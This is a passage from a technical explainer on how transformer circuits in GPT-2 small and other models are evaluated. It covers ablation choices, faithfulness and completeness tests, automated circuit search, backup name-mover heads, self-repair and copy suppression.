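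A circuit half the size did at least as well. As a baseline, the team kept 13 of the circuit's heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. This smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the intact model, a shortfall of 3%. The team still preferred the larger circuit because it did better on some of the completeness tests.

One of the circuit's discoverers later applied causal scrubbing to it. When the hypothesis allowed the MLP blocks on every path, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. Under a stricter hypothesis that also limited the routes through the MLP blocks, it kept 22%. The results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviations, 57 and 64 percentage points, were larger than the averages.

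The researcher suggested that the scores were lower because resampling does more damage here than averaging, and because causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the original test kept or removed whole head outputs. In the original test, a name mover can read an induction head's output directly at the second "John", even though the proposed circuit routes this information through the S-inhibition heads. Causal scrubbing removes this direct path. The researcher still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many more paths matter and that nobody has a short description of them.

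### Six choices in every test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

| Choice | Main options | The test behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output | Nodes |
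| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another input's activation, or noise | Mean over three-name sentences |
| Token positions | All positions, or the ones the circuit specifies | The ones the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The expected result depends on whether researchers damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and on whether they change the circuit or everything outside it. Damaging a normal run gives the sufficiency and necessity tests. In a corrupted run, repairing the circuit should restore the behaviour, while repairing everything else should not. Repairing the circuit is an easier test to pass than removing everything outside it, because the repaired activations can also affect the output through connections that the circuit leaves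 out.

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with different component types, replacement values and positions to see how much these choices affect the score. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the average score from 87% to nearly 150%. The edge test is closer to the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified which connections between heads belong to the circuit. Because the edge score exceeds 100%, the circuit must be leaving out connections that normally reduce the logit difference.

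Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the same effect with the normalised faithfulness formula, which subtracts the score of an empty circuit. Their version of the 26-head circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the IOI scores. Faithfulness rises steadily with the number of sentences behind each average, and Wang and colleagues used only around seven per template. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few sentences pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over more sentences only removes information. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues, who averaged over 128 sentences, got more than 87%.

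The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the per-prompt percentages.

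The scores also vary widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model's logit difference on average but not on many individual sentences. Some scores reach tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. Outliers don't account for all of the variation, since the middle half of the scores can span up to 50 percentage points.

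### The docstring circuit

A second circuit shows that the same change of method doesn't always change the score in the same direction. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found it in 2023 in a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The model completes the documentation of a Python function. If the function takes the arguments "file", "run" and "client", and the documentation has described "file" and "run", the next argument name should be "client".

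Heimersheim and Janiak measured how often the right name had the highest logit. When they resampled whole heads at all positions, the docstring circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the intact model on 56%, so the two seemed to match almost perfectly. The circuit did much worse when Miller and colleagues resampled edges instead, but its score rose again when they mean-ablated those edges. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions lowered its score, whereas the IOI circuit scored lower when its positions were ignored. Miller and colleagues conclude that the docstring circuit does a significant part of its work at positions outside the proposed account.

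Resampling can also introduce a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, and they took the replacement activations from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacement activations promoted the other athlete's sport. This doesn't refute the claim made by the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

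Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified, with edge ablation for edges and position-specific ablation for positions. For the other choices, they often see no clearly correct option. One reader objected that if the question is clear enough, there is a correct ablation for it. For example, zero ablation fits the question of what the model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch. Miller agreed that this was the point. On this view, the 87%, the 150% and the 50% can all be correct, because they are answers to different questions.

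### Learning the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement value is better than the others for measuring how much a component matters. They distinguish two ways replacing an activation can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needed, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for example by making later layers treat the prompt as if it contained a different name, or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

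Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with the component fixed at a, M)

Here M is the intact model, and L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from M's. In the circuit experiments, L is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the component's mean.

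No replacement value picked independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Suppose fixing the component at 1, 2 or 3 gives an average loss of 0.5, 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. Picking among the three with equal probability gives 0.5 on average, and no other random mix of them can give less than 0.2. In zero, mean and resample ablation, the value doesn't depend on the prompt, so the loss can't be lower than with the best constant, and any extra loss must be due to spoofing.

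On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation is 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to a missing component comes from the value that replaces it.

The choice of ablation method also affects how good the manual IOI circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found has 29% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other methods, automatic search found circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85% lower loss. They regard this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the manual circuit is based on a detailed understanding of the heads and probably contains the important ones.

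This argument relies on the manual circuit, which the test is supposed to check. The constants are also fitted to each circuit to bring its output as close as possible to the model's. A low loss therefore shows how well a circuit can perform with the most favourable constants, and its performance might depend on them. For the 26-head IOI circuit, Zhang and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.906 under optimal ablation, slightly below the value under mean ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, because optimal ablation minimises the divergence between predictions, while faithfulness compares average logit differences.

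### Searching for edges automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and several programs now do the search. ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, automates the way in which researchers patch back from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph, and store the model's activations on corrupted prompts.
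2. At the output, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the stored value.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model and the reduced one. If it has risen by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, and then for earlier components until the search reaches the input.

ACDC's threshold determines the size of the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68. But its results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case they changed with the order in which ACDC tried the edges.

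ACDC reruns the model for each edge, while edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients. EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's values on the normal and corrupted prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the edge's value. The gradient can be close to zero where EAP measures it, even when replacing the whole value would have a large effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore introduces EAP-IG, which adds up gradients at several points on a straight line between the two inputs.

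Edge Pruning searches for a circuit by putting a gate on every edge and training all the gates together. Gradient descent adjusts them to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while closing as many gates as possible. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) notes that in large models these circuits can still have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

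A circuit's size depends on both the model and the search method. With a related gate-based method, Li and Janson found an IOI circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss. The number of edges in a published circuit is therefore only an upper limit on how many the behaviour needs at that level of accuracy.

### A curve over circuit sizes

All these methods have a setting that balances circuit size against faithfulness, so comparing one circuit from each may mostly compare the settings. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, therefore plots faithfulness against the fraction of edges in the circuit. The area under this curve measures how faithful the circuits are, with higher being better, and the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 measures how far their behavior is from the model's. A method does well if its circuits are good at many sizes,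 regardless of the threshold its developers prefer.

Large circuits dominate both areas because the benchmark weights each stretch of the curve by its width. The stretch from 20% to 100% makes up 80% of the width, while everything up to 1% makes up less than 1% of it. Most of the circuits in this section are close to 1%. The areas are useful for ranking search methods, but judging how well a small circuit explains a behaviour requires the individual points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked especially well.

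### The prompts that the model gets wrong

The scores so far measure how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps. Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits also make the same mistakes as the model. They fixed a set of possible answers for each prompt and recorded which one had the highest logit in the intact model and in the circuit. They then measured how often the two agreed, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer.

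For IOI, the possible answers are the two names in the prompt. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table gives results for the manual circuit and three circuits found automatically.

| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
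| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| | Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| | Optimal | 0.869 | 99.7% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| | Optimal | 0.985 | 99.8% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
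| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| | Optimal | 0.971 | 99.2% | 15.2% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits give the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. Guessing at random between the two names would match about half of the errors. The circuits match fewer because they usually give the correct name where GPT-2 small doesn't.

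Combining the two groups of prompts would hide this. A rule that always gives the correct name agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the test prompts, because the model is right that often. The manual circuit agrees with the model on slightly under 99%, so it predicts the model's choice of name no better than assuming the model is always right.

The faithfulness of the Edge Pruning circuit depends heavily on the ablation. Zhang and colleagues selected the circuit by its score under resampling, where it reaches 1.002 on the test prompts. Under mean ablation its faithfulness is 1.486, so the same edges separate the names by much more than the full model does. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most errors, but it contains a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small.

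High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's errors on the docstring task either. The manual circuit has a faithfulness of 1.017 under mean ablation but matches only 35.8% of the model's errors. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges has a faithfulness of 0.651 but matches 69.4%. On prompts the model gets right, the EAP-IG circuit agrees with it 65.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the manual circuit. Which circuit is better depends on whether one wants to reproduce how well the model performs or the actual answers it gives.

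Close calls explain only part of the gap in circuits' agreement with the model between prompts it gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model barely prefers one name, a small disturbance can change the answer, and a circuit is bound to disturb something, so agreement would be lower on errors if more of them were close calls. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired prompts the model got wrong with prompts it got right that had nearly the same difference between the model's top two logits. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. Among these pairs, the manual circuit under mean ablation still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the right prompts and only 14.8% of the wrong ones, so close calls explain very little of its gap. They explain more for EAP-IG, whose gap shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points.

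Results differed on the multiple-choice science questions in MIB. On the harder questions, for a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for wrong answers, so the gap disappeared. On the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma-2 2B at several circuit sizes.

Another possibility is that the search data contain few errors. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the IOI circuits wrong. But Gemma gets 38% of the harder science questions in its search data wrong, and a circuit with 1% of its edges still agreed with Gemma on 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of wrong ones. Gemma's circuits for these questions score 1.00 on the benchmark's area measure, where 1 means matching the model's average performance. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI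 raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Whether a circuit should have to reproduce a model's errors is debatable. Redwood Research had argued that explaining a model's complete output would mean explaining its noise, which is unnecessary if the aim is to explain why it performs well. Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict one kind of failure. Because the circuit detects repeated names, they added a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. But diagnosing ordinary failures with a circuit requires one that reproduces them, and at least some of the errors this circuit doesn't reproduce are not noise.

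### What 63 more nodes restore

To find out where the missing errors come from, Zhang and colleagues extended the manual IOI circuit. Each node was one head at one position, so the 144 heads and 25 positions gave 3,574 possible additions to the original 26 nodes. They used gradients to pick promising additions, then tested these on the full training set. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised extra nodes and any large loss of agreement on right answers. The final extension had 63 nodes.

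On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model gets wrong, the extension raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors under mean ablation from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the prompts that the model gets right fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers. On another sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

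Making the circuit bigger isn't enough to produce this gain. Random extensions with the same structure reached between 17% and 41%. Adding a constant in favour of the subject's name reached 20% with the same loss of right answers. The improvement also held under resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on right answers also rose. Still, the extended circuit has more than three times as many nodes as the original and misses a quarter of the errors.

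Many of the recovered errors depend on the object in the sentence. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small predicts "Courtney" and the original circuit predicts "Sara". The added heads carry information from "bone" that changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Transferring only this change in the S-inhibition heads' output into the original circuit caused the circuit to make the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts.

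They also replaced the information coming from the object with what the word "snack" would have produced, leaving everything else unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so, much of the object's effect goes through these heads. It isn't known which property of the word matters.

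Other errors start at the correct name's position, where five first-layer heads change how later layers represent the name and therefore the keys that the name movers match against. The name movers then attend less to the correct name, while the negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to, attend to it more. Transferring the keys at this position into the original circuit reproduced the mistake on 35 of the 137 prompts, while transferring those at any other position reproduced it on none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either change alone is enough to cause the mistake on at least 18 prompts.

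## Name prediction in GPT-2 small: removing the circuit and finding backups

A circuit that reproduces 87% of a behaviour may be only one of several mechanisms for it, because a sufficiency test switches off everything outside the circuit, including any other mechanisms. To find these, researchers remove parts of the circuit from the intact model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, which copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

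### Two tests called completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same heads. Let F(C) and F(M) be the average logit differences of the circuit alone and of the intact model, and let K be any subset of the circuit's heads. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. If K is empty, the score is just the gap between circuit and model that the sufficiency test measures.

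Suppose heads A and B act as an OR gate, so the model scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A circuit containing only A scores 1, so its faithfulness is 1. Now let K be A, and remove it from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, but the model still has B and scores 1. The incompleteness is therefore 1, and it falls to 0 only if we add B to the circuit.

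A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tested only a sample. Removing each of ten random subsets gave small incompleteness scores, as did removing each group of heads in turn. The team then built ten more subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the score most. These scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference, which matches the circuit's faithfulness score only by coincidence. Most of these damaging subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the team had no interpretation for them. The 13-head baseline circuit looked less complete than the full circuit on the random subsets and the groups, but it did about as badly as the full circuit on the worst subsets.

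Like Marks and colleagues, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test with the same name in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They ablate the whole circuit and measure how far performance falls towards that of the fully ablated model. This takes one measurement instead of a search, and it avoids the risk that a small sample of subsets misses the ones that would show the circuit is incomplete.

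The second test is the first test with K set to the whole circuit, so a circuit can pass the second and still fail the first with a different K, as these made-up cases show.

| What the task needs | Proposed circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 | 1, when K is A |
| A and B | A | 0 | 0 | 1, when K is empty |
| D, and also A or B | D and A | 1 | 0 | 1, when K is A |

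In the second row, removing A stops the behaviour, so the circuit passes the removal test even though it can't do anything alone. A sufficiency test would reveal this. The last row is more troublesome because the circuit passes both tests. Suppose D detects the repeated name, and either A or B can then copy the other name. The circuit of D and A has perfect faithfulness, and removing it brings the model to 0 because B needs D's output. To expose B, we have to remove A and keep D. The name-prediction circuit has roughly this structure, since the name movers and their backups both depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition.

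### Why damaging and repairing find different parts

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. In each gate, several components send information to one receiver. At an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

Most search methods corrupt parts of a normal run, which researchers call noising. Corrupting any one sender of an AND gate makes the gate fail, so the search finds every sender. At an OR gate, corrupting either sender alone changes nothing, so EAP, which estimates each edge's effect separately, can miss both. ACDC keeps one of the two, because once it has discarded one sender, it can't discard the other. Which one it keeps depends on the search order.

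Denoising, which repairs a corrupted run, finds the OR senders that noising misses, because restoring any one of them restores the gate. It misses AND senders, which noising finds, because restoring one has no effect until the other is restored too. Both methods find ADDER senders.

Backups create a conflict between faithfulness and completeness in small circuits. A model might get one point from an AND gate with two senders and another from an OR gate with two senders. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains both AND senders and one OR sender, but removing it leaves the other OR sender, which still earns one point. The smallest circuit whose removal brings the score to 0 contains both OR senders and one AND sender, but it earns only one point on its own. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out backups.

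Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits using both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On name prediction, the effects of removing edges matched these labels. Removing one edge of an OR gate changed the output very little, and removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. OR gates also mostly joined heads with the same role in the manual circuit, whereas AND gates joined heads with different roles.

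On three tasks, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as noising circuits of the same size, but removing them reduced the model's performance more. They also varied less between searches. With Edge Pruning on name prediction, two noising circuits of 5,000 edges differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined ones. This is expected if each noising search keeps an arbitrary edge from every OR gate.

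The number of edges with each label is a poor measure of how common each gate is. The researchers matched the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits because otherwise ADDER edges would be mislabeled. But when two sets are the same size, the number of edges found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second, so the AND and OR counts are equal whatever the model does.

### How the backup name movers came to light

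Wang and colleagues noticed that several heads filled each role in their circuit, so they removed all the name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. Performance fell surprisingly little, so they repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output, this time with the name movers removed. They called the eight most influential heads backup name movers.

These heads behaved in several different ways before the removal. Four behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied them. Another attended more to the first mention of the subject, and the last seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses.

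Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover to backup heads on a new set of prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The table shows each set of heads' direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
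| Total logit difference, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Ablation removes a contribution of 2.52, but the total falls by only 0.28. The eight backup heads supply an extra 1.11. The other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, add another 1.16, mainly because they no longer push against the right answer. The heads named backups therefore provide only about half of the compensation from heads.

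Ablating several heads together shows the redundancy more clearly. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating both groups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, although the effects of ablating the heads one at a time add up to only 0.67. Even with all eleven ablated, the model kept about half of its logit difference, so the name must also reach the output in other ways.

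### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so would reward a model for having them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer in language models recalling facts, another layer compensated. Damage to a layer usually affected only a small number of later ones.

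They also found that late MLP blocks lower the logit of whichever token currently has the highest logit. This can look like a backup even when no other component has taken over. Suppose an attention layer raises the correct token's logit by 2.0, and a late MLP block lowers it by 0.8 in response. If ablating the attention layer also stops this response, the logit falls by only 1.2, because the 0.8 reduction disappears too.

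Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount it adds to the right token's logit through its own output, leaving aside anything it does by way of later components. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. They therefore define

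self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 normally removes almost all of that effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula, applied to the logit difference instead of a single logit, gives a self-repair of 2.24 for the model in the table above, or 89% of the 2.52 it lost.

Many heads showed self-repair on a million tokens of the text used to train Pythia-1B, and the researchers found it in other model families too. To make sure they were measuring repair of a head's actual function, they also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in later layers were still partly repaired.

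The amount of repair varied widely around these averages. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another. In the second case, the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. A fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of every late head's effect gets repaired, would therefore be wrong for most heads and most prompts.

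Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure S of its size before the model computes logits. If ablating a head shrinks the stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no attention or MLP layer after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

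If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Normalisation offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. This share depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. They also traced the MLP effect to small sets of neurons that differ between prompts.

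Normalisation seems to play a smaller part in the name-prediction backups. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling at its normal values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance. The other heads' importance fell, so the backups stood out more.

### Whether a backup belongs in the circuit

Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, used a toy model to examine what the definition of completeness implies. In the model, head A does half of a task. Head B1 does the other half and keeps head B2 inactive, but B2 takes over if B1 is removed. A circuit of A and B1 reproduces the whole behaviour but is incomplete, because removing B1 damages the circuit but not the full model. A complete circuit must include B2, even though B2 does nothing in the intact model. Niels and Iván call this requirement a design decision that one can argue for or against.

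The argument for leaving B2 out is that the model doesn't use it to produce its answer, so adding it to an explanation of an ordinary run makes the explanation longer but no more accurate. The argument for including it is that people also use circuits to predict the effects of changing a model. Gong and colleagues point out that someone could believe they have removed a behaviour when the model still produces it by another route.

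The backup name movers are a less clear-cut case than B2 because they also act in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57, over a fifth of what the name movers contribute. When the researchers reduced the name movers' output in steps of 25%, the backups' importance rose at every step. The backups may therefore contribute more on any ordinary prompt where the name movers are weak, which is a good reason to include them.

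If the question is how much of the behaviour a circuit produces, though, a backup head should get credit only for its contribution in the intact model. Its larger contribution after other heads are ablated reflects the model's response to their removal. Some of that response comes from rescaling by layer normalisation, which no head performs, so a circuit of heads can't include it.

### Finding heads that matter only after damage

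Measuring one component at a time in the intact model cannot identify a perfectly inactive backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with an output of the form q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the main mechanism is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup's activation. When q is 1, the output doesn't depend on b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient of the output with respect to b is 0. A component with no connection to the output would give the same measurements.

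Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already knows about, here the three name movers:

1. Ablate each other head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known set, then ablate each other head in addition and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the heads by how much their effect grew.

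The researchers weight the changes in the logits by the model's normal output probabilities, so changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. They then check how often a documented backup head ranks above a head that isn't one. This happens in 94% of pairs, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. The result depends on removing the right heads. When they remove other sets of three heads that do similar damage, the figure is about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

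To test whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete, the researchers removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much logit difference each lost. This repeats the comparison in the first completeness test, but for only one set of removed heads, K, and it measures the logit difference lost rather than the amount remaining.

| Circuit | Incompleteness | Documented backups among the eight added heads |
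|---|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without backups | 0.474 | – |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 | 8 |
| Primary circuit plus eight heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.236 | 4 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads with the largest effect after removal | 0.181 | 1 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.499 | 0.25 on average |

Adding random heads, as a control for circuit size, didn't help. Adding the method's eight heads roughly halved the incompleteness and did better than adding the documented backups, although only four of the eight were documented backups. A simpler ranking, which skips the subtraction and picks the heads with the largest effect after removal, did better still, although only one of the heads it picked was a documented backup. A low incompleteness score for one K is therefore poor evidence that the added heads are the backups.

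Gong and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, they ablated the name movers while holding the chosen heads at their normal outputs, so that the chosen heads could not respond to the damage. This removed 0.90 of the logit difference with the method's eight heads, 0.57 with the documented backups and 0.27 with random heads, which shows that the method's heads do some of the repair. In the second, they ablated the chosen heads along with the name movers and compared the result on each prompt with the result of ablating the documented backups instead. The average gap was 0.99 for the method's heads, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for heads chosen by the simpler ranking. Since the method's heads were not much closer than random ones, they match the documented set only roughly.

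Only this circuit has documented backups to compare the method's results with. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve other tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't find the main mechanism itself, and its results get worse if the starting set contains heads from outside the circuit.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

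Researchers can also look for a second mechanism by deleting the first and running the whole search again. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a different task, in which a model has to predict either a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm". In GPT-2 small and three larger models, they used EAP-IG to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then removed each circuit's edges and ran EAP-IG on what was left. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges.

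| Model | Best replacement, whole circuit removed | Best replacement, 20 connections removed | Everything except those 20 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

No replacement came close to doing the task. Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the original edges are necessary. They add that they could have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or that shows up only with a different search objective.

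The last column gives the faithfulness of the whole model after corrupting only the 20 connections, which is an ordinary necessity test. The rest of the model scored at most 0.056, so a search within it could do better only by leaving out harmful connections. This suggests that the second search had little chance of success, so it adds little to the necessity test.

It also leaves open the possibility, listed in the last row of the first table, that a backup depends on part of the circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important in these circuits and appears to carry information about the verb. If a second mechanism gets information about the verb through the same block, removing that connection disables that mechanism too. In name prediction, Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed only the last step and left the heads that detect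 the repeated name in place. Removing those heads as well would probably have hidden the backups.

### Minimality

Completeness alone would be easy to achieve by including every head in the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also require that each head in the circuit is needed. For a head v, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

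is large. The set K is there to protect backups. In a circuit with two heads that can each do the job, removing one changes nothing, so neither would seem necessary. If K is the first head, removing the second takes the score from 1 to 0, and both pass.

All 26 heads in the name-prediction circuit passed, usually with the rest of the head's own group as K. But a small effect was enough to pass, since the least important heads changed the score by only about 1% of the intact model's logit difference, or roughly 0.04. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a head can count as needed even if the circuit does better without it.

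Niels and Iván show that dividing a model more finely can make a circuit with unnecessary parts count as minimal. In their example, component A does the task perfectly, a second component always adds 1 to the output, and a third always subtracts 1. Removing only the second or only the third makes the answer wrong, so all three components pass the minimality test. But removing both changes nothing, and A alone is also faithful, complete and minimal. If one treats the cancelling pair as a single component, that component fails the test.

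In the same example, a circuit with A and only one of the cancelling components is incomplete, because it gives the wrong answer where the model gives the right one. Oddly, removing that component makes the circuit complete. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality on every subset of components, not just on single components, which would catch the cancelling pair. For 26 heads, that again means testing about 67 million subsets.

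## How much of one attention head a single job takes

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of one component's work a single mechanism explains, whereas a circuit test starts from a behaviour and looks for the components that produce it. The component is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which is the eighth head in the eleventh layer (both counts start at 0) and one of the two negative name movers in the name-prediction circuit. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions to one mechanism.

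### Copy suppression

Given "All's fair in love and", the layers before head 10.7 favour "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared. The right continuation is "war". Copy suppression then works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text, here "love".
2. The head attends back to the place where that token appeared.
3. The head lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war" and all the other tokens.

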